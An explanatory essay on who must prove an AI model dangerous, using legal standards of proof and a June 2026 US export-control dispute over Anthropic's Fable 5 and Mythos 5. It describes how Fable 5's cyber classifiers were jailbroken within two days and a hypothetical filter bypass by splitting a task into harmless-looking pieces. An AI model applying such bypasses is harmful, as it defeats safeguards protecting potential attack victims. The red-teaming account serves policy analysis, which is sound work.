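# Who must prove that an AI model is dangerous: burden of proof and standards of evidence when developers and governments disagree

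## What is in dispute, and the terms of proof

Advanced AI models can write software, search it for security flaws and explain laboratory methods. Programmers and biologists want these abilities, and occasionally so do people who want to break into a hospital network or grow a pathogen. Developers test their models for such misuse before releasing them, and several governments now run their own tests. Developers and governments sometimes reach different conclusions. In June 2026, one such disagreement led to a US government order that took two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline for about two and a half weeks.

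Courts and regulators have long decided questions under uncertainty, using rules about who must bring evidence, how convincing it must be, and who loses if it is inconclusive. These rules need a definite claim, and "this model is dangerous" is too vague. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, described the dangerous properties of models as "murky and contested". They saw uncertainty about both how to measure those properties and which ones should cause concern once observed.

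### Four claims in one

Someone who argues that a model is dangerous enough to restrict is making four claims. The capability claim is that the model, without safeguards, can carry out a harmful task or guide a person through it. The uplift claim is that this adds to what people can already do. The safeguards claim is that the developer's protections (training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, monitoring accounts) fail to contain the capability. The harm claim is that the resulting damage is likely and large enough to justify a restriction.

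In a hypothetical case, a developer and a government agency both test a new model on software that controls water-pumping stations. The model finds seven of the ten security flaws planted in the test software, and both sides accept that figure. The agency points out that a moderately skilled attacker working without AI finds one. The developer answers that the same attacker can already download a free model that finds six. On safeguards, the developer reports that its filters stop 99% of harmful requests, but the agency's testers got past them in two days by splitting the job into harmless-looking pieces. The developer replies that it would have closed a real attacker's account by then. The agency says a single successful attack could leave a city without water. The developer says that utilities can use the model to find and fix the same flaws first, and that few groups attack pumping stations.

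The two sides agree on capability but disagree about uplift, safeguards and harm. Neither side is lying or has misread a result, and running the ten-flaw test again would not narrow their disagreement.

Developers and governments can disagree even about capability, because rules can differ in how much of it must be shown. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal for government oversight of the most advanced models, deliberately covered models that *could* have dangerous capabilities as well as those that do, because many of its proposed precautions have to start before anyone knows what a model can do. It is much easier to prove that a model could have a dangerous capability than that it does. An official can support the first claim with the computing power used in training or the model's general performance, but the second requires a test result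 on the harmful task itself. The proposal conceded that nobody had drawn a clear line for "sufficiently dangerous", and that its definition was too imprecise to write into regulation.

### Uplift, and the choice of baseline

Uplift is how much more a person can do towards a harmful goal with the model than without it. Sources differ on what the person without the model can use instead. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, describes studies that compare using a model with a "status quo" such as using the internet. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) measures from a baseline of attackers who use little or no AI. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), counts only "material uplift" beyond "other publicly available research or tools". That is close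 to marginal uplift, which is measured against the best tools already available, including other AI models.

The choice of baseline can decide the dispute. In the pumping-station case, the new model adds six flaws out of ten for an attacker who had no AI, but only one for an attacker who had the free model. Marginal uplift better shows what restricting this one model would achieve, because attackers could still find six flaws with the free model. But if a government looks only at marginal uplift, each developer can argue that its model adds little to the one released just before, and a series of small steps can take attackers from one flaw to ten without any step being large enough to act on.

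Organisations mean different things by "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares how four of them use the term. The research organisation RAND counts any improvement in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK's testing institute focuses on bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. Anthropic has a similar focus, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but doesn't define uplift in a way that researchers could measure. OpenAI seldom uses the term, and when it does, it means the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison. Two parties could therefore both report "no significant uplift" after measuring different quantities.

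Another dispute is how much uplift is enough. The framework that requires "material" uplift gives no amount, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* marks it down for that. Uplift also has no single scale. The cybersecurity study distinguishes between a higher chance that an attack succeeds, a larger number of attacks, and the ability to attack bigger and better-defended victims. A model might leave an attacker's success rate unchanged but let the attacker try fifty times as often.

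A finding of no uplift can also leave the capability claim open. In a 2025 laboratory study by the organisation Active Site, language models did not uplift novices. One natural explanation was that the models gave good advice but the novices lacked the tacit knowledge, gained only through hands-on practice, to carry it out. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice, so inexperience was not the only barrier. They also found that the advice had become more accurate by 2026. A developer who cites the 2025 result to defend a newer model is therefore relying on a weakness that the newer model may not have.

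Official US guidance on all this is still a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) appeared on 24 November, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the agency is taking comments until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the federal government now uses in place of "artificial intelligence", as Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reported.)

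### Safeguards and harm

Testers who want to know what a model can do at its worst often switch its safeguards off. The result is evidence of the model's capability, but not of what a member of the public could get from the released product. Conversely, a model that refuses every harmful request in a test may still have the capability, and someone may later find a jailbreak, a way past the safeguards. Anderljung and colleagues treated these as two separate regulatory problems: dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and undetected, and misuse is difficult to prevent once a model is in wide use.

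The harm claim depends on facts about the world outside the model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks the risk into factors that include how many attempts each attacker makes a year, how likely the steps of an attack are to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. Its method estimates these factors first for attackers with little or no AI, then for attackers helped by AI. Suppose, in the pumping-station case, that 200 groups each make two attempts a year, that the new model raises their chance of success from 1% to 1.5%, and that each success costs $5 million. Over 400 attempts, that means two extra successes and $10 million of extra damage a year. If there are actually 2,000 such groups, the extra damage is $100 million a year.

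Nobody measures most of these inputs directly. The methodology relies on experts to judge how a benchmark score translates into a change in each factor, then uses simulations to carry their uncertainty through to the total. This makes the assumptions visible, so an opponent can challenge a particular number, but they are still judgements rather than observations. Part of the harm claim is also a value judgement, because two parties with identical estimates can still disagree about whether $10 million a year justifies taking a useful model away from its users.

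### Burdens of proof

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties, which New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?* distinguishes. The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence for a question to be considered at all. The burden of persuasion determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle the question. The two can fall on different parties. vLex's *§ 4.05 Key Points* gives the example of self-defence. In some places, a defendant must first produce some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then disprove it.

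A rule for AI models could divide the burden of proof in the same way. An agency might have to produce a working jailbreak before the developer has to respond, and the developer might then have to persuade the decision-maker that its safeguards are adequate despite the jailbreak. The burden of persuasion matters most when evidence is thin, as it usually is for new models. If the government bears this burden, the model stays on the market in doubtful cases, and the risk is wrongful release, which leaves a dangerous model available. If the developer bears it, doubtful cases lead to withdrawal, and the risk is wrongful restriction, which blocks a model that was not dangerous enough to justify it.

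Under these definitions, the party claiming danger can be the developer rather than the government. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2, saying that people might misuse it, for instance to produce fake news. Many researchers thought the danger was overblown, and the company released the full model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. A developer can withhold its own product without proving anything, but it does need proof if it wants the state to restrict a competitor's similar model, or if officials want access that it would rather refuse. Its warning is not necessarily an admission against its own interest, because talk of danger can advertise a model's power or help to bring in rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

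### Standards of proof

A standard of proof is how probable a claim must be before a decision-maker may act on it. The least strict of the familiar US standards is reasonable suspicion, which requires specific facts that point towards wrongdoing, not just a hunch. A police officer needs it to stop someone briefly in the street. A preponderance of the evidence means that the claim is more likely true than not. In *E.M.D. Sales v. Carrera*, a 2025 case about overtime pay that HR Dive covered, the Supreme Court called this the usual standard in civil litigation and reserved stricter standards for cases where a statute or the Constitution requires them, and a few other rare cases. Clear and convincing evidence makes a claim highly probable. A state needs it, for example, to commit someone to a psychiatric hospital indefinitely. Proof beyond reasonable doubt, the strictest standard, is for criminal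 convictions. Only preponderance translates neatly into a number, a probability above 50%. Which standard suits a dispute about a model depends on how much harm each kind of error would do.

Any of these standards is harder to apply than it looks because the case rests on four claims. Suppose a decision-maker thinks the capability claim is 80% probable, and that each of the others is 80% probable if the ones before it hold. Each claim passes the preponderance test, but the chance that all four are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, which fails it. For the whole case to be more likely than not, each claim would need to reach about 84%. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen raised this difficulty about civil trials in 1977, and legal scholars still argue over it. A rule for AI models therefore has to specify whether its standard applies to each claim separately or to all of them together,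 since an agency with the same evidence could win under one reading and lose under the other.

Statistical significance in science is a different kind of standard. Kelly and colleagues ask for a significance level of 0.005 before a trial supports a novel claim about cause and effect. This limits how often a trial would find an effect when none exists. Meeting the threshold does not make the effect 99.5% probable, and a small trial that misses it does not show that uplift is absent.

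### What a reviewing court asks

Substantial-evidence review limits how far a court may second-guess facts that an agency has already found, whereas a standard of proof sets how sure the fact-finder must be. Despite its name, the test is not demanding. In *Biestek v. Berryhill*, a 2019 ruling on disability benefits, the U.S. Supreme Court required only "more than a mere scintilla", meaning evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate. Findings that pass are conclusive. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, repeated *Biestek*'s statement that the bar "is not high". Another opinion, available on FindLaw, puts the requirement below a preponderance of the evidence and describes the test as less demanding than the one appeals courts apply to a trial judge's findings of fact.

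Suppose the agency in the pumping-station case finds that the safeguards fail, and the developer challenges the finding in court under this test. The judges ask only whether a reasonable official could reach that finding on that record, and the testers' two-day break-in would probably be enough. If the agency had found that the safeguards hold, the developer's figure of 99 in 100 would probably have been enough too. An agency's victory in such a case therefore shows that its finding was reasonable, which is weaker than showing that the model is dangerous. In *Biestek*, the Court held that even an expert witness's refusal to hand over the private survey data behind her testimony did not automatically disqualify that testimony.

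### The bodies that test and restrict

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is part of NIST, an agency of the US Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, before taking its current name. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its duties also include guarding against foreign regulation that would burden American technology, so the government's main civilian tester also has a promotional role. NIST's list of its duties does not include the power to block a model.

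The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also in the Commerce Department, runs US export controls and can compel a company to obtain a licence. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals-intelligence service, brings classified knowledge of cyberattacks. Its Super Intelligence Security Center, CAISSI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA together wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which sets out voluntary practices for developers.

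The UK AI Security Institute, a research body inside the British government, tests models with their developers' cooperation and, according to NIST, has worked jointly with CAISI. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act and can demand information from them.

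## The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 dispute of June 2026

Anthropic was the first to say that these models could be dangerous. In April 2026 it announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would not release it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to twelve large American firms, and later to others, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, reported in May, supported the warning. The institute tried a newer version of Mythos on two simulated networks built to test hacking. The model completed one in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

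Anthropic and the government already had reasons to distrust each other. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. A few weeks before the June order, officials threatened export controls because a foreign telecommunications company they suspected of links to China had access to Mythos. Anthropic cut off that company's access. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, part of the government wanted restrictions before anyone had reported a failure in Fable's safeguards.

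### Release, report and shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same new model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to trusted Glasswing partners. Fable 5, which has much stronger safeguards, was available to anyone. Its most important protection is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation for dangerous cybersecurity requests and pass those requests to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the classifiers to stop many harmless requests as well, so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

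The case for releasing Fable 5 depended on these safeguards. In the system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tasks such as developing exploits, while Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because the classifiers sent cyber requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic described breaking the safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

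Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way past them. Amazon told Anthropic, and on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House and then Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Accounts differ on how Jassy came to tell the government. Herrera and Nolan's sources said that he mentioned the finding during a call about something else, and that he was worried about every leading developer's models. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, who said that the company was answering a government request for feedback. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

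The two sides also describe Friday 12 June differently. An Anthropic source told Axios that officials phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. In three calls with officials, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information and did not agree to withdraw the model.

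At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that the company now needed a licence to provide either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, and faced criminal and civil penalties for doing so without one. The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models off for everyone. Lutnick seems to have wanted this. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official who said that Amodei called Lutnick back after realising the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

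### The talks and the terms of return

Anthropic's engineers reached Washington that weekend and met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. On Thursday, four Members of Congress (2026), two from each party, wrote to Lutnick asking for the factual basis of the order, the technical evaluations behind it and the names of the bodies that ran them. They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem, and what it would take to lift the controls. Duncan (2026) reported that day, in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*, that the government had still given no official explanation.

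The talks turned to repairing the safeguards. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, Anthropic wanted to prove that it had already solved the problem and was only fine-tuning its changes. CAISI (now CAISSI) and the NSA judged those changes inadequate, and Anthropic made further changes.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, which he reserved the right to change at any time. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Fable 5 remained restricted. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, which makes sense if the government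 was mainly worried about who could use the model, because officials can vet 100 organisations but not the general public.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that he cited an evaluation by BIS, the export-control bureau, of the "diversion risks" the two models then posed. Diversion here means the models reaching people the government wants to keep them from. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 was still available only to some US organisations, and Anthropic was working with the government to restore access for its other US and foreign partners.

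According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. In the remaining cases, Anthropic said, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, so it shows that Anthropic fixed the reported fault but not how well the classifier blocks techniques that nobody has reported yet. The new classifier also blocks ordinary users' harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say by how much.

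Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, and to have its own staff help the government's testers. It would report significant jailbreaks to officials, share each new safeguard for independent testing, and provide computing power for government research. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others began drafting a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

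According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The only source for this view is Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in reporting it. The official who said CAISI found the first repairs inadequate spoke anonymously and had an interest in showing that the government's pressure had achieved something. Both accounts could be true, because CAISI could have thought the safeguards stronger than any other developer's and still wanted this particular gap closed.

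### The government's case

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's side in a post on X on 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown a way through the barrier between Fable 5 and the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, the administration asked Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused, saying that the jailbreak was not serious. Sacks considered it serious because, he said, it let people operate a cyberweapon. He said the government had acted reluctantly and wanted Fable 5 back on the market once Anthropic had repaired it. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces the opening of the post, in which Sacks says that he had talked to people inside and outside government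 and was setting out "what I believe to be true", so his account is at least partly second-hand.

Other officials made their accusations anonymously. One blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Another said that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Anthropic had said publicly at launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible, so both sides agree that it knew of the risk but disagree about whether releasing the model was reckless.

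These complaints are mainly about how Anthropic behaved, and a company can respond badly to a warning even when the fault is trivial. But its behaviour is somewhat relevant to the safeguards, because how well they work depends partly on how quickly the developer repairs them. An official who believed that Anthropic would dismiss a serious jailbreak would have reason to trust its safeguards less.

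Officials also made the most serious technical accusation, telling Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If that is right, anyone who learned the technique could have used Fable 5 as if it were Mythos 5. An official told Politico that the White House had "run" Amazon's findings past the NSA and felt it had "proof". Neither the NSA's assessment nor the reports from the other five companies are public.

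One official answered the objection that other models were just as capable by telling Axios that the government did not regard them as national security threats because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. For models at or above that level, the official said, the government first had to make sure that its own national security systems were ready. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that, on the night of the order, an official had also said the model should stay locked down until that work was done, perhaps within weeks. A better classifier would not have addressed the concern about the government's readiness.

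*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said that the White House imposed the limits partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

The government's argument is stronger than the charge of recklessness suggests. Anthropic had said that the underlying model was too dangerous for the public and that its safeguards made Fable 5 different. Outsiders got past those safeguards within two days. If one company's researchers could do that so quickly, a hostile intelligence service might find something worse. Temporarily withdrawing a model that had been on sale for three days might reasonably seem less harmful than waiting to find out. *Anthropic disables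 Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who said of Anthropic's publicity, "They wrote the legal predicate themselves."

### Kessler's testimony

At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July, reported by S&P Global (2026), BIS undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this was the job of another part of the Commerce Department, and named CAISI.

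Kessler also confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but he said that an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence, does not require their approval. The government could therefore impose the restriction with fewer departments checking its reasoning than when it decides on a licence application.

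It is unclear from Kessler's evidence when the evaluation took place. The government had reviewed Fable 5 before its release. Anthropic said it had received explicit approval to deploy the model, although people close to the company told Axios and Politico only that the government had not objected. If Kessler meant this earlier review, it had not led officials to stop the release. If he meant work done after Jassy's call, the government had about a day to do it before sending the letter. An official told Axios that the government ran its own tests "once it became apparent" that the issue needed attention, which could mean before or after the letter.

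### Anthropic's case

Anthropic objected first to the procedure. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had offered only "verbal evidence" of a possible jailbreak. Press reports of the letter largely support this account. Bloomberg found no explanation in it of why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that Lutnick did name a danger, which was use by military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Naming that danger does not tell a company what evidence the government has found. Anthropic had seen a written report that it believed was the basis of the order, but it had to infer that this was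 the evidence it needed to answer.

Anthropic also denied refusing to fix anything. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a demand to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's initial position had been "this is not a real issue" and that it would do nothing. Amodei's request for more information is consistent with both accounts. The company thought it reasonable to ask for the evidence before withdrawing a product, but officials who thought they already had proof could take the request as a refusal.

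Anthropic also claimed that the flaws were minor. In its statement of 12 June, it described a narrow jailbreak that revealed "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". It added that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful tasks, despite thousands of hours of attempts by its own staff, outside firms, the US government and the UK AI Security Institute. On 30 June, Anthropic disclosed that in one case the model had also produced code demonstrating how a vulnerability could be exploited. It had not mentioned this code in its first statement, and the code is the part of the result that most resembles an attack.

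Anthropic then argued that weaker models could do the same. It reported that many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, identified the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. For the exploit demonstration it tested eight models:

- from Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8
- from OpenAI, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5
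- from Moonshot, Kimi K2.7

All eight models produced the demonstration, including Haiku, from Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, which suggests that it required little skill. On this evidence, what Amazon's researchers obtained added almost no uplift.

However, the comparison covers only what the researchers obtained. The officials who spoke to Fox Business claimed that the bypass gave access to everything Mythos could do. Testing that claim would require using the bypass on harder tasks, such as attacking a whole network, to see whether Fable 5 then outperformed the other models. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, and the officials have published nothing to show that it did. The public evidence better supports Anthropic's position on this point, but people with access to the NSA's assessment may know more.

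Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law. It objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that every developer's safeguards have such gaps, so applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

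### What outside experts made of the findings

Before the order, Anthropic privately gave Amazon's paper to Katie Moussouris, a specialist in how organisations handle software vulnerabilities. She founded Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper. The researchers had used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 produced repairs, and the researchers took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test whether the repairs work. Such a script may work by triggering the flaw, so this could be the output that Anthropic called a demonstration of an exploit.

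Moussouris concluded that this was "not a guardrail bypass". Defenders find, fix and test flaws in this way every day, and she argued that removing the ability would make the model worse at defence without hindering attackers, who would soon have equally capable foreign and open models. She thought that the behaviour could not "meaningfully be fixed". Anthropic did block it, but programmers now have more harmless requests refused, as she had predicted.

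Her assessment carries weight because she read the Amazon report and explained her reasoning. But Anthropic chose her and gave her the report. She also assessed only that report, while officials said they had heard from at least five other companies.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They said Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. They listed American and Chinese models that could reproduce the reported results, and noted that Fable 5's safeguards were so strict that security workers joked about them on launch day. Moussouris said her colleagues signed without reading the paper. The letter is therefore useful evidence about the other models, which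 many signatories use at work, but weak evidence about what Amazon found. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer and one of the best-known critics of the order, later reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and saw no risk that other publicly available models did not also present.

### The staggered release of GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June, the day that Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would go only to customers the administration had approved, about 20 at first. OpenAI said it was limiting the release at the government's request (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). It also said that Sol was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that the model did not cross OpenAI's own risk threshold. It conceded that Sol could pose unforeseen risks, especially when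 people combined it with other tools, and gave this as one reason for the phased release. But it did not want this kind of government approval to become "the long-term default". In early July the wider release was still on hold, and OpenAI was in daily technical talks with officials.

In OpenAI's case the restriction came before general release, and neither the company nor the White House cited a jailbreak. Formally, OpenAI agreed to a request, but two weeks earlier the government had forced a competitor's models offline. Kessler later made the pressure explicit when he told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process for sharing models with the government. President Trump had set up that process by executive order on 2 June.

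### Which of the four claims anyone tested

The capability claim had the best support before the order. Anthropic had tested Mythos 5, and the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model's predecessor. Neither side disputed that Mythos 5 without safeguards was very good at hacking. The security experts disputed only that it was uniquely good, which is a point about uplift.

Anthropic ran the only published tests of uplift, and the government has not released its own. By the night of the order, Anthropic had checked that other public models could find the reported flaws, and it published a fuller comparison on 30 June, as the controls were ending. The official who said that no other model surpassed the Mythos bar was comparing the models overall, whereas Anthropic was comparing the results of one bypass with what other models could do. Both could be right, because Mythos 5 could be far stronger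 than GPT-5.5 even if this bypass got nothing from it that GPT-5.5 could not provide.

Safeguards received the most testing, before and after the order. Anthropic, outside firms and the two governments attacked them before release, and Amazon's researchers got past them in the days that followed. The NSA looked at Amazon's findings before the letter went out. During the talks, CAISI and the NSA assessed Anthropic's repairs, and CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, according to Anthropic. Nobody seriously disputes that Amazon's technique got Fable 5 to do something its classifiers were supposed to stop, but Anthropic and officials disagree about whether that was dangerous. Anthropic says that the technique worked only on probably harmless requests that the company blocks as a precaution, while officials say that it opened up the whole model.

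No one has published a test of the harm claim. In his letter, Lutnick named foreign military intelligence services as the danger, and BIS later said it had evaluated the diversion risks, but the government has not published an estimate of how likely such use was or how much damage it might do. On 12 June, when Fable 5 had been public for three days, Anthropic said it knew of no jailbreak that had led to a harmful result.

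## Who has to prove what

In June the government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without publishing its evidence. Anthropic then had to convince officials that its fixes were good enough before Fable 5 could return. Under a different rule, both models might have stayed on sale given the same evidence.

Suppose the developer and the agency in the pumping-station case have finished testing. The agency's testers got past the filters in two days, but nobody knows whether the developer would have noticed a real attacker and closed the account within that time. An impartial official who has read all the evidence thinks the two answers are equally likely. What happens to the model then depends on the burden of proof, and there are four main ways to allocate it.

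### The government must prove danger

If the government bears the burden of persuasion, the model stays on sale unless the government shows it is dangerous. US workplace-safety law works this way. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the legal limit for benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high doses, from 10 parts per million of air to 1. OSHA had not found that exposure at 10 parts per million had ever caused leukaemia. Its policy was to presume that a carcinogen is unsafe at any level unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage.

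The US Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980. Four of the nine justices held that OSHA first had to find a significant risk and could not make industry prove that a safe level existed. Only three of the four joined the passage requiring OSHA to show that a significant risk was "at least more likely than not". A fifth justice voted against the limit because he thought Congress had given OSHA too little guidance.

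The burden was lighter than it sounds, because the three justices did not ask for anything close to scientific certainty and allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. They considered a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly insignificant, but said that a reasonable person might act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour. OSHA failed to meet the burden because it never estimated how large the benzene risk was. It later made that estimate and issued the same limit again in 1987. The old limit stayed in force for the nine years between the two rules, and the delay probably harmed some workers' health.

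In the pumping-station case, the agency would lose because it has not shown that the safeguards fail against a real attacker. It might be able to find out by opening an account, behaving like an attacker and seeing how long the developer takes to close the account. In the benzene case, the appeals court ruled on a side issue that if nobody disputes that a simple test would settle a question, the agency has to get the answer before it regulates. The Supreme Court left that point undecided.

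The benzene decision interprets one statute and does not bind Congress. The justices noted that Congress had sometimes required opponents of a rule on a toxic substance to prove that the substance is safe. A law on AI models could do the same.

### The developer must prove safety

US drug law already puts the burden of proof on the maker, who cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The FDA must refuse approval if the maker's tests do not show that the drug is safe for its intended use, or if there is too little information to tell. The maker must also provide "substantial evidence" that the drug works. In drug law this phrase means adequate and well-controlled trials, a far stricter test than the "more than a mere scintilla" that the Supreme Court required in *Biestek*.

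Thalidomide shows what this rule can prevent. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell the drug as a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more. She had no proof that thalidomide caused birth defects, which doctors recognised only in late 1961. If the FDA had needed such proof to block the drug, it would have gone on sale. The rule also delays drugs that turn out to be safe, and this harm is harder to see because nobody can name the patients who would have recovered.

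Under a rule like this, the pumping-station model would stay off the market until the developer showed that its monitoring worked. The developer runs the monitoring system and has records of the accounts it has closed, so it could probably show this faster than the agency could.

How much the burden matters also depends on the standard of proof. If the standard is "more likely than not", the burden matters only when the evidence is evenly balanced. If a developer has to show that safety is 95% probable, it loses whenever the official puts the chance of danger above 5%.

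### A measurable fact triggers a presumption

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), a number that is fairly easy to check (Article 51, in the European Commission's text updated to July 2026). Such a model counts as having systemic risk, and its provider takes on extra duties.

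Article 52 sets out how a provider can contest this classification. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, it may argue that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. If the arguments are not good enough, the Commission rejects them and the classification stands. In the Commission's view, the provider has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. The provider cannot rely on its safeguards to avoid the classification, because the classification depends on what the model can do.

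The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, using criteria in an annex to the Act. After six months, the provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but must give new, objective and detailed reasons.

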